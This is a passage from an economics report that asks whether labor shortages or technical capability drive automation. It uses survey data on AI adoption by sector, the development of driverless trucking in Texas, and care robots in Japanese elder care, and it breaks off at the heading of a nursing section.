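The survey's wording changed again on October 19, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to start asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In the latest figures, the first with the new wording, the rate in health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%. The new wording could have caused the drop, but it could also be chance, since the sector's figure had moved by about three points between surveys before.

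Sectors that do mostly physical work are behind in using AI. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that agriculture, transportation and construction lag nationally, while information, professional services, education and finance lead. As in the New York Fed's survey, North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI most often said it didn't apply to their business, although a manager who knows little about AI might give the same answer.

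Surveys of workers and firms give different results for some sectors. Allen reports that 63% of workers in finance and 62% in professional services used generative AI at work in late 2025. His figures for manufacturing imply that use rose from about 25% to 40% of workers in a year, nearly the same as the average for all workers. At the same time, only about 12% of manufacturing firms reported using AI. The gap between workers and firms probably has the same causes as the disagreement between the national surveys.

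The surveys also count very light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the Census data, only about 10% of firms that used AI said it had taken over a task from an employee. The surveys can also miss older automation, since a firm with 50 older welding robots could truthfully say that it uses no AI.

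### Ranking sectors by exposure and labor scarcity

As a rough test of whether exposure predicts the order of sectors, the table matches six sectors with the exposure scores of the job families that Sartor and colleagues compared. This comparison does not appear in any of the sources, and the matches are approximate. The score for professional services is the average of the scores for legal, business and financial, engineering, and computing jobs.

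| Sector | Firms using AI | Job family used for the scores | AI exposure | Robotics exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 40% (May 2026) | Computer and mathematical | 1.45 | −1.11 |
| Professional services | 33% (end of 2025) | Average of four families | 1.21 | −0.95 |
| Finance | 30% (end of 2025) | Business and financial | 1.19 | −1.03 |
| Health care | 21% (December 2025) | Healthcare practitioners | 0.12 | 0.06 |
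| Retail | 14% (May 2026) | Sales | 0.62 | −1.00 |
| Manufacturing | 12% (November 2025) | Production | −0.80 | 0.98 |

The rank correlation compares each sector's place in two lists. With n sectors, and d for the difference between a sector's two places, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For AI exposure, four sectors have the same rank in both lists, and health care and retail are swapped. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders of six sectors would match at least this well. A different mix of job families could put finance above professional services in exposure, which would lower the correlation to 0.89.

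The correlation for robotics exposure is −0.71. The survey barely counts robots, so its ranking of sectors by "AI use" is mostly a ranking by software use. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that sectors suited to robots avoid automation.

Labor scarcity would predict this ranking less well, at least by one measure. In the earnings calls that Harford and colleagues analyzed, companies in construction and transportation talked about labor shortages more than those in most other industries, yet these sectors are among those that use AI least. If they have the worst shortages and the lowest AI use of eight sectors, the best case for the scarcity explanation is that the other six are in the same order on both lists. Construction and transportation then each differ by six places between the lists, and the other sectors each differ by two. The squared differences add up to 2 × 36 +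 6 × 4 = 96, and the rank correlation is 1 − 576/504, or −0.14.

The openings and quits rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) might rank the sectors differently, and the earnings-call data end in 2021. With six or eight sectors, one misplaced sector can change a correlation a lot. A survey of driverless trucks or warehouse robots could put the physical sectors first.

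Health care shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to Kent Applied, nursing homes and other residential care facilities, which are known for staff shortages, use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient providers.

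## Trucking

Trucking ranks near the bottom in surveys of AI use, but those surveys barely cover driverless trucks, which would do the job that trucking companies say they can't fill. The steps in the development of driverless freight are dated, so it is possible to check whether each came when drivers were scarce or when the trucks improved.

### The dispute over driver numbers

American trucking companies have reported a driver shortage since soon after the industry's deregulation in 1980. The American Trucking Associations (ATA) estimated the shortage at 80,000 drivers in 2021, up from 61,000 three years earlier (Goodkind, 2021, *A shortage of 80,000 truck drivers is wreaking havoc*). That was equal to roughly 2% of the country's workforce of about 3.5 million truck drivers. The ATA had earlier forecast a shortage of 174,000 by 2026, according to Talking Logistics' *Truck Driver Shortage*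 (2019).

In *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2019), Burks and Monaco challenged this view, finding that the market for truck drivers works about as well as any other blue-collar labor market. It tends to be tight, but nothing stops people from entering or leaving the occupation, so higher pay should bring in more drivers over time. Phares and Balthrop found in 2021 that drivers respond to pay at least as strongly as workers in other occupations when they choose jobs.

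Burks and Monaco trace the impression of a shortage to long-distance truckload carriers, which haul full trailers for one customer at a time, often far from the driver's home. Turnover at these carriers has been very high for decades, but they employ only about 20% of tractor-trailer drivers. The ATA agrees that the problem is in this part of the industry, but argues that turnover is different from a shortage and that a long-term shortage also exists.

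Much of the disagreement is about pay, because a carrier may find it cheaper to accept the shortage than to end it. If 90% turnover costs $7,200 a year for each post, a $10,000 raise that ended turnover would still lose the carrier money. Lockridge (2019) reports in *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage* that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who own their trucks, says there is only a shortage of pay and an abundance of poor treatment.

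Waiting time is part of that treatment. Long-haul carriers usually pay by the mile, so drivers earn little or nothing while waiting for a warehouse to unload the trailer. At 60 cents a mile and 55 miles an hour, a three-hour wait costs a driver $99 in lost mileage pay. Waiting also wastes labor that the industry already has. If drivers average seven hours of driving a day, ten more minutes each per day would raise the supply of driving by 2.4%, about as much as hiring the 80,000 missing drivers.

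Drivers and carriers have different concerns. In a 2024 industry survey that Murray (2025) presents, carriers ranked the driver shortage third, while drivers left it out of their top ten. Drivers ranked parking first, pay second, waiting at customers' facilities fourth and autonomous trucks ninth. By the 2025 edition, the shortage had dropped out of the top concerns, which Fleet Maintenance's *ATRI Top Concerns* (2025) attributes to falling trucking employment and a three-year freight recession. Carriers worried most about the economy, lawsuits and insurance, while drivers named pay, parking and English tests, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Bye-bye driver shortage* (2025).

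So the shortage comes and goes with the amount of freight. It returned in 2026, when FleetOwner's *Driver shortage reemerges as fleets face fewer than 20,000 build slots* described the labor market tightening after a few years of less talk about shortages. FleetOwner identified the core issue as retention rather than recruitment, which is closer to Burks and Monaco's account than to the ATA's.

### Foreign drivers and English tests

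Government policy also reduced the supply of drivers. In 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy moved to restrict "non-domiciled" commercial licenses, which states issue to foreign nationals who are not permanent residents. Overdrive estimated that this would push 200,000 drivers out of the industry, almost 6% of all drivers and two and a half times the ATA's 2021 shortage estimate. Federal and state officials also tightened enforcement of the requirement that drivers speak English. Chambers' *An Introduction to the Driver Workforce in Transportation* identifies recruiting and retaining qualified drivers under these policies as the industry's main constraint. The ATA did not raise its shortage estimate in response, and by late 2025 it was emphasizing drivers' qualifications over their number.

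It is hard to tell how much the limits changed driver numbers or freight rates. The 200,000 is the number of people the policy targeted, some of whom may keep driving until their licenses expire, or permanently if courts or states intervene. The market tightened in 2026, but both a loss of drivers and a recovery in freight demand would tighten the market and raise rates.

The license limits, like the end of the bracero program, removed workers for reasons unrelated to machines. Researchers may eventually be able to use them to test whether carriers that lose more drivers buy more driverless trucks. The limits did not cause driverless freight to start, because it was already running on Texas highways when Duffy acted.

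### From failed startups to driverless freight

Self-driving truck companies mostly failed in the early 2020s. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, recounts that Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, TuSimple retreated from the United States, and Embark went public, collapsed and was acquired. Waymo and Uber both started truck programs and abandoned them. Kodiak moved from interstate highways to hauling sand for oil and gas wells, where the environment was more controlled.

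Paxton blames regulation, safety and the difficulty of the technology. Highway driving is harder to automate than its monotony suggests, because a heavy truck needs a long distance to stop and so has to recognize hazards far ahead. A mistake at that speed can kill people in other vehicles, so developers have to prove that very rare failures are rare enough to be acceptable. Developers were struggling in the same years that the ATA counted its largest driver shortage.

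Of the surviving companies, Pittsburgh's Aurora Innovation reached the highway first, starting regular driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The trucks still drove themselves, but each trip again needed a person, so for over a year they did nothing to relieve a shortage of drivers. Kodiak had deployed driverless trucks earlier, delivering two before 2025 began to Atlas Energy Solutions, which hauls sand in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico.

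Aurora opened a second route, the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, in autumn 2025 (Trucking Dive, 2025). The table draws on that report, Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Paxton, Transport Topics, and Mogg's *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (2026).

| Date | Total driverless miles | Trucks and routes |
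|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Over 100,000 | Five driverless trucks |
| January 2026 | Over 250,000 | Seven more driverless routes announced in February |
| April 2026 | Over 370,000 | 12 routes, some still supervised |
| June and July 2026 | 440,000 | 25 trucks operating, 10 driverless routes |
| September 2026 | Over 500,000 | Goal of 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year |

Aurora's driverless mileage is small. From January to June, the company added 35,000 to 40,000 driverless miles a month. It reported that its driverless trucks for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week each, a pace at which two or three trucks would have covered the monthly total. By the end of April, Aurora's trucks had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles, including supervised trips, and about 7% of those miles were driverless.

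In July 2026 Aurora launched its second-generation system on International trucks. It had bought the trucks itself, so it no longer needed Paccar's observers. Aurora (2026) expected the new hardware to cost half as much as the old hardware and to last a million miles. The system's sensor has a range of one kilometer, which gives a truck traveling at 65 miles an hour about 34 seconds to react. Roush, which installs the system, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by October.

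Orders followed the improvements, though not all were firm. In spring 2026, Hirschbach Motor Lines signed a memorandum of understanding for 500 trucks. Deliveries were planned from 2027, but the final contract was not yet signed. The carriers Value Truck and Charger Logistics had also signed agreements by July. Volvo planned to run its own trucks without drivers on Aurora's system from early 2027, while Paccar's chief executive said in July that the company did not plan to remove drivers yet.

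The price customers pay doesn't yet show whether the automated system is cheaper than a driver, because investors are covering most of the cost. In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora took in $1 million in revenue and spent $6 million providing the service, plus $159 million on research and development. Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. If each truck covers 225,000 miles a year, as the Werner trucks were on course to do, that is about $1.80 a mile.

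### The warning triangle rule

One obstacle to driverless trucks was a federal rule about stopped trucks. When a heavy truck stops on a highway, its driver has ten minutes to set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, on the road. A truck with nobody in it can't do that. Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, but the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused in December 2024.

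Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) overstates the rule's effect by calling it a de facto ban on driverless trucks. Aurora wrote in *Standing Up for Safety* that the refusal would not keep it from following the existing rules at its launch, and it launched several months before the rule changed. But a carrier with thousands of trucks could hardly keep people close enough to reach every breakdown within ten minutes.

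On October 9, 2025, FMCSA granted Aurora a three-month waiver, and later a second that ran until July 9, 2026. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) describes Aurora's application for a five-year exemption, which would also cover other companies' driverless trucks. Aurora reported that 34 trucks had traveled over 500,000 miles under the first waiver, with the lights on for almost ten hours in total, and that none had been in a collision while stopped with the lights on.

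Ten hours is very little evidence about a rare event such as a car hitting a parked truck. In comments that CDLLife (2026) collected, opponents also object that a light on the cab doesn't warn drivers before they come over a hill or around a curve. Aurora replies that warning triangles blow over and that placing them puts a person in traffic.

### Why Texas came first

Aurora, Kodiak, Bot Auto and Waabi all run trucks in Texas. Mogg attributes this to the state's long interstates, large volume of freight and relaxed regulation, although since 2026 operators have needed authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Dry weather also gives companies whose trucks can't yet handle heavy rain a good reason to start in the southern states. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the company had cleared its trucks to drive through dust storms but was still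 testing them in rain and heavy wind.

California shows how much the law matters. Aurora and Kodiak both have offices in Mountain View, yet the state banned testing of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 28, 2026. It issued its first permits to the two companies in August, as Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and the trucks must mostly avoid roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less.

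The truck drivers' union, Teamsters California, petitioned a court on August 5 to repeal the rules. It argues that the state didn't properly study the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks or give enough weight to the danger to other road users. The case is about procedure, but drivers would have less reason to sue if they expected carriers to use the trucks only for jobs that nobody wants.

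A shortage of drivers doesn't seem to explain Aurora's first route, Dallas to Houston. The trip takes about four hours, so a driver can return the same day and sleep at home, which long-haul drivers say they rarely get to do. The second route, Fort Worth to El Paso, does fit the scarcity explanation. Aurora told investors that the route is hard to staff and hard for one driver to finish in a day, since the trip takes about ten hours and federal rules limit driving to 11. Aurora had an interest in saying so, but the driving time supports its claim.

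### The work that people still do

The system drives on highways and a few miles of local road at each end. In May 2026 Aurora was still testing fueling and weigh station stops with people supervising, and was preparing to drive inside customers' yards. People load, unload, inspect and repair the trucks, and deliver to shops and restaurants in cities. McLane, a food distributor that uses Aurora's trucks, says its drivers still focus on the last mile.

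The waivers also exclude tank trucks and double or triple trailers. Aurora wanted its exemption to include those, but it did not ask to carry hazardous materials.

If driverless trucks take the long stretches, drivers could work shorter routes and sleep at home, which could make the job more attractive. Hirschbach's chief executive describes the plan that way. Carriers would then be using the trucks for the jobs with the highest turnover, as the adoption rule predicts, but they might also need fewer drivers in total.

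Driverless trucks are far from closing any driver shortage. Aurora expects its system to more than double the miles a truck covers, so 200 driverless trucks would do the work of a little over 400 ordinary ones. Even if each of those had its own driver, that would be about 0.5% of the 80,000 drivers the ATA counted as missing.

### Robotaxis

Taxi and ride-hailing companies began using driverless vehicles earlier than highway carriers and on a much larger scale, though they had no comparable shortage of drivers. Almost anyone with a car and an ordinary license can drive for a ride-hailing company, which can raise fares temporarily when too few drivers are working. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California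 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Across all its cities, it gives more than half a million rides a week.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo chose the comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference over that many miles.

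Aurora's record is much weaker evidence. The company reports no collisions attributable to its system, but by June its trucks had driven about 440,000 driverless miles, roughly a six-hundredth of Waymo's total. With no events in N miles, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at

3 / N

which here is one collision in about 147,000 miles. Human truck drivers have serious crashes far less often than that, so the record can't yet show whether the trucks are safer. It also leaves out collisions that Aurora attributes to someone else.

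Waymo built its record mostly on city streets, but in November 2026 its cars had trouble on freeways. Several entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It reported no injuries or collisions, and its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

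The company with the most driverless miles still struggles with construction on freeways, which makes it less surprising that freight took so long. Construction zones are also harder for trucks than for cars. In May 2026 Aurora was preparing to run its trucks driverless through what it called the full spectrum of complex construction on its highway routes.

### Trucks in mines and oilfields

The mining companies Codelco, in Chile, and Rio Tinto, in Western Australia, began using driverless haul trucks in 2008. These trucks carry ore at low speed along fixed routes on private roads, and the mine controls every other vehicle on the site. Drivers are also expensive there, because companies have to fly them to remote mines, house them and pay them enough to accept the conditions.

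Both explanations predict early adoption in that situation, so the mines alone don't show which is right. Kodiak's sand trucks are a similar case. According to Trucking Dive, its chief executive, Don Burnette, told investors that remote industrial sites have even more trouble recruiting and keeping drivers than long-haul carriers do. Yet he also called long-haul trucking the company's primary focus. According to Kodiak (2026), it had 35 customer-owned trucks working with nobody in the cab by mid-2026. Its highway trucks between Dallas and Houston still carried an observer, whom it aimed to remove by the end of the year.

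| Work | Driverless service began | Hiring drivers | Driving conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks in remote mines | 2008 | Hard and expensive | Private roads, fixed routes, low speed |
| Robotaxis | 2020 | Fairly easy | City streets, mostly at moderate speed |
| Sand hauling in the Permian Basin | By the start of 2025 | Hard | Remote roads, controlled sites |
| Long-haul freight | 2025 | Disputed, and easier than in 2021 | Public highways at high speed |

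Driving conditions, not hiring difficulties, explain why driverless vehicles reached highways last. Neither explains why robotaxis came before driverless sand trucks, which had emptier roads and a worse driver shortage. Market size probably explains that order, because a robotaxi developer can hope to serve every large city and so can raise far more money to solve a harder problem. AT&T similarly automated its city telephone exchanges long before its small-town ones.

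### Which explanation fits the dates

Technical capability fits the timing much better than labor scarcity does. Carriers complained of a driver shortage for about four decades without getting a driverless truck. When the ATA put the shortage at 80,000 drivers in 2021, developers had nothing reliable to sell, and several soon failed. When Aurora launched in 2025, freight was in recession and the shortage was disappearing from the industry's list of concerns. If scarcity had set the date, that should have been the worst time to launch.

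A long driver shortage could still have mattered earlier by persuading investors that carriers would eventually buy driverless trucks, though investors put far more into robotaxis without a shortage. Millions of paid drivers make a large market whether or not they are hard to hire. Driverless trucks would also appeal to carriers that can hire easily, because a human driver must stop after 11 hours and the truck can keep going. Aurora expects this to double the miles per truck.

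Once the trucks work, scarcity seems to matter more in deciding who uses them first. Atlas bought them for sites that are hard to staff. Hirschbach wants them for its less desirable routes, and it placed its order in a year when the driver market was tightening again. These cases fit the prediction that shortages and capability reinforce each other. But Hirschbach's order also followed a year of improvements to Aurora's trucks, so it isn't evidence of how much the tighter market contributed.

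The next few years should provide a better test if the limits on foreign licenses keep reducing the supply of drivers. If scarcity decides adoption, the carriers that lose the most drivers should order driverless trucks first, wherever they operate. If technical capability decides it, orders should follow the routes where the trucks can legally and safely run, starting with dry southern highways, even for carriers that have no trouble hiring.

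## Elder care

Elder care in Japan has a severe, long-lasting labor shortage, and some prefectures have subsidized care robots since 2015. Nearly half of the country's residential care homes use sensors to monitor residents, but people still do most of the lifting, washing and feeding. This suggests that labor scarcity alone is not enough to automate a sector.

### Too few applicants, but low turnover

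The current figures come from 厚生労働省's *介護人材確保に向けた処遇改善等* (2026), a paper by Japan's health ministry on pay and recruitment in elder care. Japan had about 2.13 million care workers in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2022. Prefectures estimate that the country needs 2.40 million in 2026 and will need 2.72 million in 2040. In fiscal 2025 there were almost four openings for every person looking for care work, compared with 1.1 across all occupations. In Tokyo the ratio reached 8.1 in June 2026.

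Prefectures estimate how many care workers they will need in 2026 and 2040 from the amount of care that municipalities plan to provide. These estimates do not predict vacancies. The figure of 570,000 missing workers by 2040, often cited in discussions of care robots, is the 2040 estimate minus the 2022 workforce. Still, the plans called for about 63,000 more workers a year after 2022, and the workforce shrank.

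Turnover among Japanese care workers fell from 21.6% in 2007 to 12.4% in fiscal 2024, below the 14.2% average for all industries. Long-haul trucking companies can find drivers but not keep them, whereas Japanese care providers keep their staff about as well as other employers do but get too few applicants. Low pay is a likely reason. Care workers earned 314,000 yen a month in 2025, including bonuses, which was 82,000 yen less than the average for all industries. In 2020 the gap was 59,000 yen.

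South Korea also expects a substantial shortage of care workers by 2028, according to a Korea Immigration Service Foundation forecast cited in *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). But few countries outside Japan have adopted care robots widely, so most of the evidence on them is Japanese.

### What Japanese homes have bought

In autumn 2025 the ministry surveyed care providers of every kind, and 6,875 responded, about 35% of those asked. The table combines the results, reported in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業（結果概要）（案）* (2026), with those that Eggleston and colleagues took from a 2017 survey of nursing homes. Monitors are sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help. Lifting aids are powered supports that a worker wears or separate machines that help move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair.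 Communication robots provide company and conversation.

| Device | Homes using it, 2017 | Homes using it, 2025 | Buyers who had stopped using it, 2025 | Average price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 14.9% | 47.2% | 1.8% | 254,000 yen |
| Bathing aids | 2.9% | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3,318,000 yen |
| Lifting aids | 7.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 yen |
| Walking aids | About 1% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 518,000 yen |
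| Communication robots | 2.8% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 394,000 yen |
| Toileting aids | 0.5% | 2.2% | 12.8% | 418,000 yen |

The two surveys define devices and homes differently, which may account for much of the jump in bathing aids. The 2025 category covers any device that supports care or movement during a bath, so the quarter of homes counted may not all have machines that wash residents. The 2025 figures may also be too high if providers with such devices were more likely to respond. The last two columns include day centers and home-visit services.

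Software has spread even further than monitors. In 2025, 56% of residential homes used software for care records and similar work, up from 10% in 2022, though such a large rise in three years may partly reflect a change in the question.

### Monitors and lifting aids in the same homes

Monitors reliably save a little time. Instead of looking into each room at fixed times, a night worker can go mainly to the rooms where a sensor detects movement. In trials at 38 homes, monitors cut the time each night worker spent on rounds and direct care by an average of 17 minutes, according to the ministry's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of slides on care technology policy.

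The seventeen minutes saved per worker are 3.5% of an eight-hour shift. A home with three night workers saves 51 minutes in total, which makes the night easier but isn't enough to run the shift with one fewer worker. Among homes with monitors, 40% had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on each resident's condition and 36% made fewer rounds, but only 3.3% had cut their night staff.

Lifting aids should save more time. In the ministry's trials, a lifting aid let one worker instead of two help a resident to the toilet, which saved nine minutes each time. In a January 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues, over 85% of more than 700 managers agreed that lifting aids reduce the physical strain on workers. About half of the providers that bought lifting aids did so partly to attract and keep staff, compared with 36% of those that bought monitors. So the shortage was a stronger motive for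 buying lifting aids than monitors, yet far fewer homes have lifting aids, and almost one buyer in five has stopped using them.

Price doesn't explain this. A lifting aid costs less than two months of a care worker's pay, so one that did even a tenth of a worker's job would pay for itself in about 18 months without a subsidy. Bathing aids cost almost six times as much and are more common. The more likely explanation is that lifting aids save less work in daily use than in trials, because someone has to fetch the machine, fit it, stay with the resident and put it away. Eggleston and colleagues note that care robots can also create work, because staff have to deal with technical problems and help residents use them.

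### Why hands-on care resists automation

Residents' bodies are soft, differ from one another and may move unexpectedly, and a mistake during a lift can break a hip. If a robot that lifted residents alone saved ten minutes of a worker's time per lift, worth $5, and a fall cost the home $20,000, one extra fall in 4,000 lifts would cancel the saving. A home that lifts 50 residents four times a day makes 4,000 lifts in 20 days, so it would break even if the robot caused one more fall every 20 days than staff do. If a shortage doubled the value of the worker's time, the home would break even at one extra fall every ten days, but most homes would find either rate intolerable.

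When a monitor gives a false alarm, by contrast, a worker only has to walk down the corridor to check. Missed alarms are more serious, especially in homes that have cut their rounds, because a resident who falls could lie on the floor until someone happens to look in. Only a third of the providers with monitors have enough to cover every resident.

Feeding a resident carries a risk of choking, and it is one of the few times in the day when the resident has someone's full attention. In the research that Eggleston and colleagues reviewed, nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy or indirect work but worried about robots taking over bathing, feeding and companionship. Family caregivers in Hungary were also hesitant about robots for intimate tasks. Some feeding robots help patients eat more independently, but the Japanese government's list of priority care technologies defines its meal category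 as support for the tasks around meals and nutrition, not feeding itself.

One humanoid robot might eventually do several of these tasks. But Sartor and colleagues, whose exposure scores measure what robots are meant to do, wrote in 2026 that humanoids had not yet been shown to contribute to meaningful manipulation tasks. They added that investment in humanoids, training data and general-purpose robot models could improve this quickly. The ministry's list still consists of devices for particular jobs, with no category for general-purpose robots.

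### How subsidies isolated the effect of robots

In the 2017 data, homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager and to be raising pay to keep staff. Eggleston and colleagues used prefectures' subsidies as an instrumental variable to separate the effect of robots from these differences.

In 2017 the subsidies typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen. Each prefecture decided in advance how many robots it would subsidize, from none to just over one per nursing home, and homes applied on a first-come, first-served basis. Among 857 nursing homes, one more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by 43 percentage points. The average plan of 0.21 robots per home would have raised that chance by about 9 points.

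The plans are a fairly good instrument. Prefectures that offered subsidies early had similar populations and labor markets to those that didn't, and 43 of the 47 offered them by 2019, so they seem to have differed mostly in timing. But prefectures paid for the robots from a fund that they could also spend on other improvements to care, which may have affected staffing too. The researchers controlled for subsidies for recruiting staff and improving buildings, though they may have missed other things that more active prefectures did for their homes.

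They estimate that using robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. It also made homes 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem, which about a third of all homes did. The extra workers were all on part-time or temporary contracts. An average home had about 12 care workers on such contracts, and robots roughly doubled that number, while the number of regular employees did not clearly change. In an earlier version of the study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found lower monthly pay for regular nurses, which they took as a sign that the work had become less demanding.

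The staffing estimates are hard to take at face value. A typical home had 42 care workers in 2017, and few homes can have hired about 12 more because they bought sensors. Without the instrument, homes with robots had only about 4% more care workers than similar homes, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that homes with the worst hiring problems were more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. If so, scarcity encouraged adoption within the sector. The researchers also had no data on hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-time ones would count as having grown.

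### Staffing and quality in later surveys

A second study gives a more plausible size for the effect. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed homes in 2020 and again in 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024). In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that doubling the number of monitors, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with 3% more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. Staff also left less often as homes added robots.

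Care seemed to improve in most respects. Homes that added robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less often and had fewer bed sores, and staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch. But robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls. These are correlations, estimated without an instrumental variable, so improvements in a home's management between the surveys could explain both the robot purchases and the better care.

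If monitors do lead homes to employ more people, they are closer to labor-complementary than labor-saving technology, and by Acemoglu's condition a labor shortage should discourage their use. But homes also buy monitors to keep staff, which that condition leaves out. A home that can't raise pay can make the job easier instead, and so retain workers who would otherwise leave. In that case, a shortage encourages homes to buy monitors even though they don't replace any workers.

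### Fixed prices

A Japanese nursing home cannot charge more when staff become expensive, because the government sets the fees under the public long-term care insurance system and usually revises them every three years. Users pay 10% of the fee, or up to 30% if they have higher incomes, and taxes and insurance premiums cover the rest. Homes also can't earn much more by taking in more residents, because nursing homes for long-term residents are about 97% full on average. Accordingly, Eggleston and colleagues found no clear effect of robots on revenue.

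The government has not raised care fees in line with the labor shortage. The ministry's *介護分野の最近の動向* (2026) lists every fee revision since 2003. In 2015 the government cut fees by an average of 2.27%, even though it set aside money for care workers' pay. Openings per job seeker in care rose from 2.3 to 2.7 that year. The government raised fees by 1.59% in 2024 and 2.03% in 2026, or 3.7% in total. Japanese unions negotiated average raises of 5.0% to 5.3% each year from 2024 to 2026, or about 16% in total. The government also paid separate subsidies for care workers' wages, so the fees understate the growth in homes' income, but care pay has not caught up with pay elsewhere.

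The same budget has to pay for machines. Among providers with no care technology, 68% said it cost too much to buy and 49% said it cost too much to run. But two-thirds of these providers had never applied for a subsidy, and about half of the ones that hadn't applied said there was no device they wanted. For many of them, a lack of useful machines probably mattered at least as much as a lack of money.

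The government directs its subsidies to devices that already work. One program, funded with 22 billion yen from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, pays four-fifths of the cost of devices and concentrates on monitors, records software and staff intercoms, because trials have confirmed that they save time. Another pays at least half the cost of a device, or three-quarters for homes that meet certain conditions, up to 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing aid. Since 2024, homes that use all three time-saving technologies and can show results have also been able to claim a supplement of roughly 1,000 yen a month per resident.

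The subsidy strongly affects a home's decision. Half of the monitors in the survey cost 150,000 yen or less. A home that paid 150,000 yen would need 150 months of the supplement to recover it, or 30 months with a four-fifths subsidy, leaving aside the cost of the software and intercoms. Still, only 2.7% of eligible providers claimed the supplement in August 2025. Providers that claimed a smaller supplement most often said they couldn't easily equip every resident with a monitor.

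Public money can raise adoption quickly when the technology is cheap and works. In December 2025 the ministry announced wage support for some providers on condition that they join an electronic system for exchanging care plans. The share of providers on the system rose from 10% that month to 45% at the end of May.

Staffing rules also limit what a home can gain from a machine. Homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and a robot doesn't count. Providers that fall below their required staffing lose 30% of their fee, and some have told the government that this could bankrupt them, according to the ministry's *やむを得ない事情における人員欠如に係る特例的な取扱い（報告）* (2026). Since 2024, certain care homes that use several technologies have been able to run with 0.9 workers per three residents after a trial of at least three months, so a home with 90 residents could employ 27 people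 instead of 30. The ministry's staffing data for fiscal 2024 include only eight homes using this exception. Most homes have far more staff than the rule requires, with about two residents per worker in the most common type of nursing home, so the work itself limits them more than the rule does.

The ministry wants to cut working time in elder care by 20% by 2040. If its estimate of 2.72 million workers does not already assume such savings, this would reduce the need by about 540,000 people, almost the whole increase since 2022. A 20% cut is far more than the 17 minutes a night that monitors save, or the six minutes a shift that records software saved in trials. Staff spend most of their hours on physical care, so the ministry can hardly meet its target without machines that do some of it.

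### Home visits

Home care has a worse staff shortage than residential care but uses much less technology. In the ministry's figures, 83% of providers that employ home-visit aides were short of them, compared with 70% for other care workers. Only 3.1% of home-visit services used monitors, and 2.4% used lifting aids. A nursing home can use the same lifting machine for many residents, but a visiting aide would have to carry it from house to house or work with whatever is there.

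The shortage has reduced the amount of care because no machine can replace the missing workers and fees limit pay. *介護事業での人材確保実行策の検討状況* (2025), from the Japanese research bulletin ARC WATCHING, reports that the numbers of home visits and of people receiving them fell after the 2024 fee revision, in cities as well as in remote areas, mainly because providers lacked staff. The adoption rule predicts this result for a long shortage in work that no machine can yet do.

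## Nursing

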